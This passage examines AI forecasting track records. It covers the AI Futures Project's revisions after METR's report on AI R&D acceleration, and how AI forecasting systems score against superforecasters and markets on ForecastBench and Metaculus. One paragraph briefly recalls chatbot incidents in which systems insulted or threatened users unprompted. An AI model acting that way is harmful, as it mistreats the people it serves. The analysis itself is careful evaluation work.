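The AI Futures Project's November forecast came less than three months after the previous one and changed mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

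Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November. Uplift had received an especially low grade in February, but it was now the main reason to think that the scenario had been too slow. It had also contributed to an earlier revision in the opposite direction. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put fully automated coding three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because the project had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point.

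It is too early to treat the November estimate as resolved. Lorica notes that the overall acceleration could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

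This uncertainty weakens the case against the August forecast. Suppose a rival had given a 20% chance to a factor of at least 1.7. If the factor were certain, the likelihood ratio would be 0.20/0.04, or 5 to 1 in the rival's favour. If METR's findings are only four times as likely when the factor is that high as when it isn't, the ratio is

(0.20 × 4 + 0.80) / (0.04 × 4 + 0.96) = 1.60/1.12,

or 1.4 to 1.

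Other forecasters reacted to the same report. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who had expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky, now predicted very rapid progress soon. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and said that people should have updated their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies were already reporting. When several forecasters change their minds because of one report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

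Naam disagrees with the faster forecasts because of data on work inside AI companies. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that these lengths grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's data come mainly from tasks with clear answers, on which progress may be faster than on ordinary research. Since neither source's past accuracy settles which measure to use, anyone choosing between the forecasts has to judge which is closer to what they want to predict.

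### Scoring people who change their minds

A forecaster who revises often can usually point to some past forecast that looks good. Between 2025 and late 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, admirers could cite the AI 2027 scenario or the November update, while critics could cite the December 2025 model.

The remedy is to keep a dated copy of every forecast and average the scores over time, as the Good Judgment Project did. Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 50% chance for eight months, 15% for the next 11 and 60% for the last 13, and then it happens. Her final forecast alone scores 0.16, but her average over the 32 months is 0.38. The average better measures how much someone making a decision would have gained by consulting her at an arbitrary time.

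Rival forecasts should also come from about the same time, since later forecasters have more evidence. The LEAP panel answered in April and May, six months before METR's report, so its forecasts should be compared with the AI Futures Project's April medians, not its November ones.

Dated forecasts allow another check that needs no outcome. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* asked how much the authors' estimates jump in response to each new data point. Probability theory says how much they should jump on average. If a forecaster uses evidence well, her probability today, p₀, equals the average of what she expects to say later, p₁. It follows that

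average of (p₁ − p₀)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − average of p₁(1 − p₁).

The left side measures how far the forecast moves, and the right side measures how much uncertainty the new evidence removes. If someone starts at 50%, her squared movements should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the question resolves, including the final step to 0 or 1. The invented forecaster's two revisions already add up to 0.35² + 0.45², or 0.325. That can easily happen on one question, but the same excess over many independent questions would show that she overreacts to news.

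A deliberator can't use this check to judge whether the November reversal was an overreaction, because the reversal is a single large revision on one subject. In the Good Judgment Project, people who revised their forecasts in small steps were more accurate, which is a reason for some caution about large revisions. But a forecaster who receives strong evidence should revise a lot. LEAP's monthly surveys would suit the check better if the same people answered the same question many times.

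### From capability to harm

As with the Olympiad bet, a good record on the speed of progress should change only part of a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of superhuman AI by some date and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, while another gives 20% and 2%. Someone trusts the first forecaster three times as much on the speed of progress. If she applies those weights only to the arrival of superhuman AI, her estimate for its arrival is 65%. If she then weights the two forecasters equally on the chance of catastrophe after arrival, she gets 26%, for an overall chance of catastrophe of 65% × 26%, or about 17%. If she instead applies the three-to-one weights to the forecasters' overall probabilities of catastrophe, 40% and 0.4%, she gets about 30%.

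Even a forecast about capability can fail because of one component. A reader in the LessWrong discussion quoted Alexander's review of an earlier AI timelines model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to the review, her estimates of company spending and the price of computing power were close, but she assumed that better algorithms would add 30% a year when the real figure was 200%, and this error was enough to make the forecast wrong.

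The AI Futures Project makes strong claims about harm. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to give it the aims they intend, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their grades for revenue and computing power don't test the claim about alignment. Another reader pointed out that nobody can grade a statement such as "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong.

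A few of their gradable predictions come closer to harm, and the errors go in both directions. AI 2027 predicted that its fictional company would be protected against criminal gangs and disloyal employees by mid-2026, but the authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level. They also expected no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of the previous two years, when chatbots insulted or threatened users unprompted. They list the "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample, though users had partly provoked it. In the other direction, Second Thoughts quotes one of the authors as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared". Three predictions are too few to show whether the authors generally exaggerate or understate harm.

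LEAP could eventually provide better evidence if the same panellists forecast both abilities and damage, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared their scores on the two. The institute still treats how shorter-run accuracy relates to views on long-run risk as an open question. It says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it plans to return to the question when the 2022 tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, that will be too late to help anyone decide whom to trust.

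## AI systems as forecasters: ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch, a start-up that builds AI forecasters, charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. Most of the public evidence on how accurate AI forecasters are comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and from tournaments on Metaculus.

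### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark whose questions are all about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the benchmark has a new round of 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots over a certain 30 days than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will step on Mars by 2030. Entrants on the main leaderboard are shown the market's forecast for each market question as it stood about ten days before their own is due.

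The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and today's AI systems have answered different ones. To compare them, ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. For a market question, the estimate is the market's own Brier score on the day forecasts were due. If the market's probability was 20%, a forecaster's was 30% and the event happened, the market scores 0.64 and the forecaster 0.49, for an adjusted score of −0.15 (lower is better). Dataset questions have no market, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. This works only if shared questions link the forecasters, with one system answering some of the same questions as the superforecasters, a second answering some of the same questions as the first, and so on.

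Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the result as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

On the index, perfect forecasts score 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50. At that time, the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 converted to 70.6, and the best AI systems' 0.103 converted to 67.9. The institute first claimed that the index was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected index by forecasting 100%. This incentive to exaggerate is already very small with ten independent questions. The leaderboard converts only the final average Brier score to the index, so the ranking is the same under both measures.

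New systems join the main leaderboard after 50 days, because the institute found that measuring their accuracy reliably takes about that long. A preliminary leaderboard ranks them sooner, using only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April.

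### The claim of parity

The LEAP panel had forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians published in February 2026 as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a test of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters, the best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Two entries from xAI had 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

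A p-value of 0.41 gives no reason to think the two differ, but it doesn't show they are equal, since a real difference can go undetected in a small sample. By August only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The institute warns that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared about a week later. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts to businesses and governments, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that a cheap substitute is as good. Its main objection is that the human score is a snapshot from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It says about eight people answered each question on average, while even a basic job for a client uses 16 or more. Teams did better than individuals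 in the Good Judgment Project, so the benchmark probably understates what a client would get. Good Judgment's commercial interest doesn't weaken these objections, but it matters more for the claim that the company hasn't found AI systems equal to its superforecasters in client work, because it gives no scores and admits that the sample is small.

It also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market probability was in the low 90s and the AI system's was for a time below 90%. The central bank cut rates, and Good Judgment treats this as superior judgement. But if the market probability was 92%, the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour is only 1/0.92, or about 1.09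 to 1. If the bank had not cut, their logarithmic score would have been minus infinity.

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 snapshot, but had apparently published no results by early December.

### What copying the price would score

In October 2025 the best AI system on the main leaderboard was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the market's figure. Staying close to the market price is a sensible way to get a good score, but anyone who trusts such a system is deferring to the market, which they could consult for free.

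Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works out what pure copying is worth. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the analysis uses public data and explains how to repeat the calculations. These are the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Institute's own test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| Institute's own test models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
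| Copying the later price, from the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the institute's own models did little better than always saying 50%. They improved when given the price, but would have scored higher by copying it. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than copying. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". They and Cassi's system stand out because they scored four to six points higher than copying would have.

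Dominus also found that index scores from different months aren't comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though they had made no new forecasts. The leaderboard adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions back to each adjusted score before taking the square root, and that average had risen by 37%.

### One winner among 527

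With so many entries, some will score well by luck. One LEAP respondent made this point about ForecastBench: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

Dominus tested each of 527 entries against the market. Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were better at the usual significance threshold. A forecaster exactly as good as the market would pass that threshold by luck 2.5% of the time. Of the 527 entries, 437 were clearly worse than the market. If the other 90 were all exactly as good as the market, about two would have passed by luck, which is as many as Dominus found.

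The Benjamini–Hochberg correction turns this reasoning into a rule. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with

k × 0.05/527.

The rule accepts every entry ranked at or above the last one that passes. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the accepted entries will be there by luck. To pass alone, an entry needs a p-value below 0.05/527, or 0.000095. Cassi's 0.004 would pass only if at least 42 other entries had done as well. So after the correction, none of the 527 entries is significantly better than the market, and 442 are significantly worse.

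If Cassi's system kept the same average lead, it would need about twice as many resolved questions to pass a test on its own (own arithmetic). Someone who picks the top forecaster from a long list needs a longer record than someone who tests a forecaster chosen in advance.

Dominus argues that both leading entries should be tested without correction because other people had named them before his analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were selected on earlier tournaments, but less so for Cassi's system. The institute named that system for its high place on the leaderboard, and many of the questions behind that ranking were presumably also in Dominus's test. A fair test would use only questions set after the July announcement.

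The finding that nobody beats the market also needs qualifying. Dominus estimated each p-value by redrawing an entry's questions at random 2,000 times, which can't give a value below 0.0005, so no entry could have passed alone, however good it was. His test also uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price the entrants saw. A system that exactly copied the price it was shown could therefore be among the 442 entries that lost to the market.

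### Bots against professionals

To avoid rewarding lucky bots, Metaculus picks the ten bots that performed best on one set of questions and compares them as a team with ten professional forecasters on another set. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 season, in which both teams answered the same 99 questions. The professionals' forecasts stayed hidden, so the bots couldn't copy them.

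For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for what happened divided by the professionals' probability. It is therefore a log likelihood ratio on a larger scale, and negative scores favour the professionals. The last row comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant win for professionals |
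|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On the 63 yes-or-no questions in spring 2026, the bots averaged −2.51 against the professionals, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.9 to 1 in the professionals' favor over the whole set. At the summer's average, a hundred yes-or-no questions would give a ratio of only 1.3 to 1, and the summer p-value of 0.935 also gives no reason to prefer either team. These professionals forecast at the same time as the bots, so Good Judgment's complaint about an old snapshot doesn't apply.

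Single bots are less accurate than the team. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot, and in summer four did. Someone who buys forecasts from one AI company can expect them to be less accurate than the team's.

### The Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, and hundreds of people and bots enter each season. In July 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot won on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

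A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Of the ten best humans in the spring Cup, only two were in the top ten partway through the summer one, and a bot from the start-up Preseen had fallen to 40th. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The human entrants also weren't necessarily the world's best. Liang's bot was also leading a separate contest for bots at the time. That result may be more useful for choosing a forecaster than its Cup result, because by then people already had a reason to watch that bot.

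AI companies also point to their trading profits. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Repeating the market price can earn a good leaderboard score but not a profit. But newspapers report this record because it is unusual. The founder told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken the easy money. Much of the gain may have come from checking hundreds of neglected markets faster than people can, which doesn't help someone with one hard question.

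### Whose record is it?

A human forecaster with a track record will still be there next year, but developers replace AI systems every few months. ForecastBench sets questions with horizons from a week to ten years, and by the time the longer ones resolve, developers will have stopped selling the systems that answered them. Even the 50-day wait keeps the main leaderboard always behind the newest models. Metaculus let outside developers change their bots during the season, so a bot's score can combine the results of several versions.

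The deliberator could treat the developer as the forecaster, much as people trust a weather service that regularly changes its computer models. This assumes new versions are at least as good as old ones, which isn't guaranteed. When Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same instructions but different language models or research tools, the bot using GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and the bot using the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, though the difference could be luck. The deliberator could check more directly by having the old and new versions answer the same questions for a few months.

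Developers can also test a new version on past events, which is called backtesting, but the answers can leak. A model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search tool may find a page edited after the event. In March 2026 the best AI systems had a Brier score of 0.103 and the superforecasters 0.086. If the answers to one question in six leaked to a system with a true score of 0.103, it would score 0.086, matching the superforecasters. A deliberator should therefore give much less weight to a backtest than to forecasts made before the outcome.

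Backtesting does let a developer wipe a system's memory, give it a snapshot of the information available on some past date, and run it again with different instructions, which is impossible with a human forecaster. This shows which changes help, and whether the system gives the same answer twice. But a thousand reruns on fifty events still provide only fifty outcomes. If a developer tries 100 equally good versions, and luck alone gives each one's average Brier score a standard deviation of 0.01, independently of the others, the best will look about 0.025 better than the average. That is more than the gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters in March. The remedy is again to test the chosen version on new questions.

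### Ten bots with one model

Different AI forecasters often use the same language models. In Metaculus's spring survey, the ten highest-scoring developers who replied all used a GPT-5 model (5.2 or later), and nine used GPT-5.4. If a model is wrong about a subject, the bots that use it will probably make the same mistake. If the bots' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten of their forecasts would reduce error less than averaging two independent ones.

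Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch and Preseen for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Their forecasts were 7% and 8.8%. The agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate if both systems share a model or read the same news articles. A human superforecaster's answer of 5–10% probably adds more evidence, unless she used an AI system for her research, as many superforecasters now do.

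Adding more bots to a team can lower its score. In summer 2026 the team of ten scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus attributes a similar drop in spring to the weaker bots included in larger teams. Choosing the better forecasters worked better here than averaging everyone, unlike in the 2022 tournament on existential risk.

### Conditional and long-range questions

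People making decisions often need to know what would happen if they took some action. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Alexander reported this in Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 after talking to researchers at the institute. The experts he consulted thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and the institute expected better measurements within a few months.

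A correct conditional forecast can still mislead someone choosing a policy. If a bad economy makes a party more likely to win, bad economies will be more likely when that party wins, even if its policies are harmless. To test whether AI systems can separate cause from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, so they can measure that decision's effect and compare it with the forecast. Skill at predicting the game may not carry over to real governments, but the researchers may learn how much accuracy falls when questions are causal.

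Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have been too cautious about AI progress. Alexander's example is that in summer 2026 both gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. One explanation is that these errors are correlated and should count as a single error. Another is that starting from past rates of change works well in other fields but fails in this one. The institute's researchers said that telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow from that progress.

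Alexander also asked the two companies' systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 1% and Preseen's at 2.2%. His movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided not to defer to the forecasts. He argued, reasonably, that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves, and that AI experts had sometimes beaten superforecasters on AI. But he admitted that he had rejected the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his view. People can guard against this by deciding, before they see the forecasts, which kinds of question they will defer on.

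A forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks human judgement still has an advantage over AI when forecasting several years ahead, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. Alexander knows of one study of 25-year forecasts, and all its forecasters were human.

ForecastBench has many questions about improbable events. About half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and on these the average entrant does worse relative to the market than on uncertain ones. But the Brier Index, like the Brier score, changes little when a forecaster confuses one small probability with another. Suppose that on half of the questions the true chance was 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction through AI, and a system forecast 3%, the experts' median. If the system was as accurate as the market on all other questions, this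 error would lower its Brier Index by about 0.06 points, compared with a gap of one point between Cassi's system and the superforecasters.
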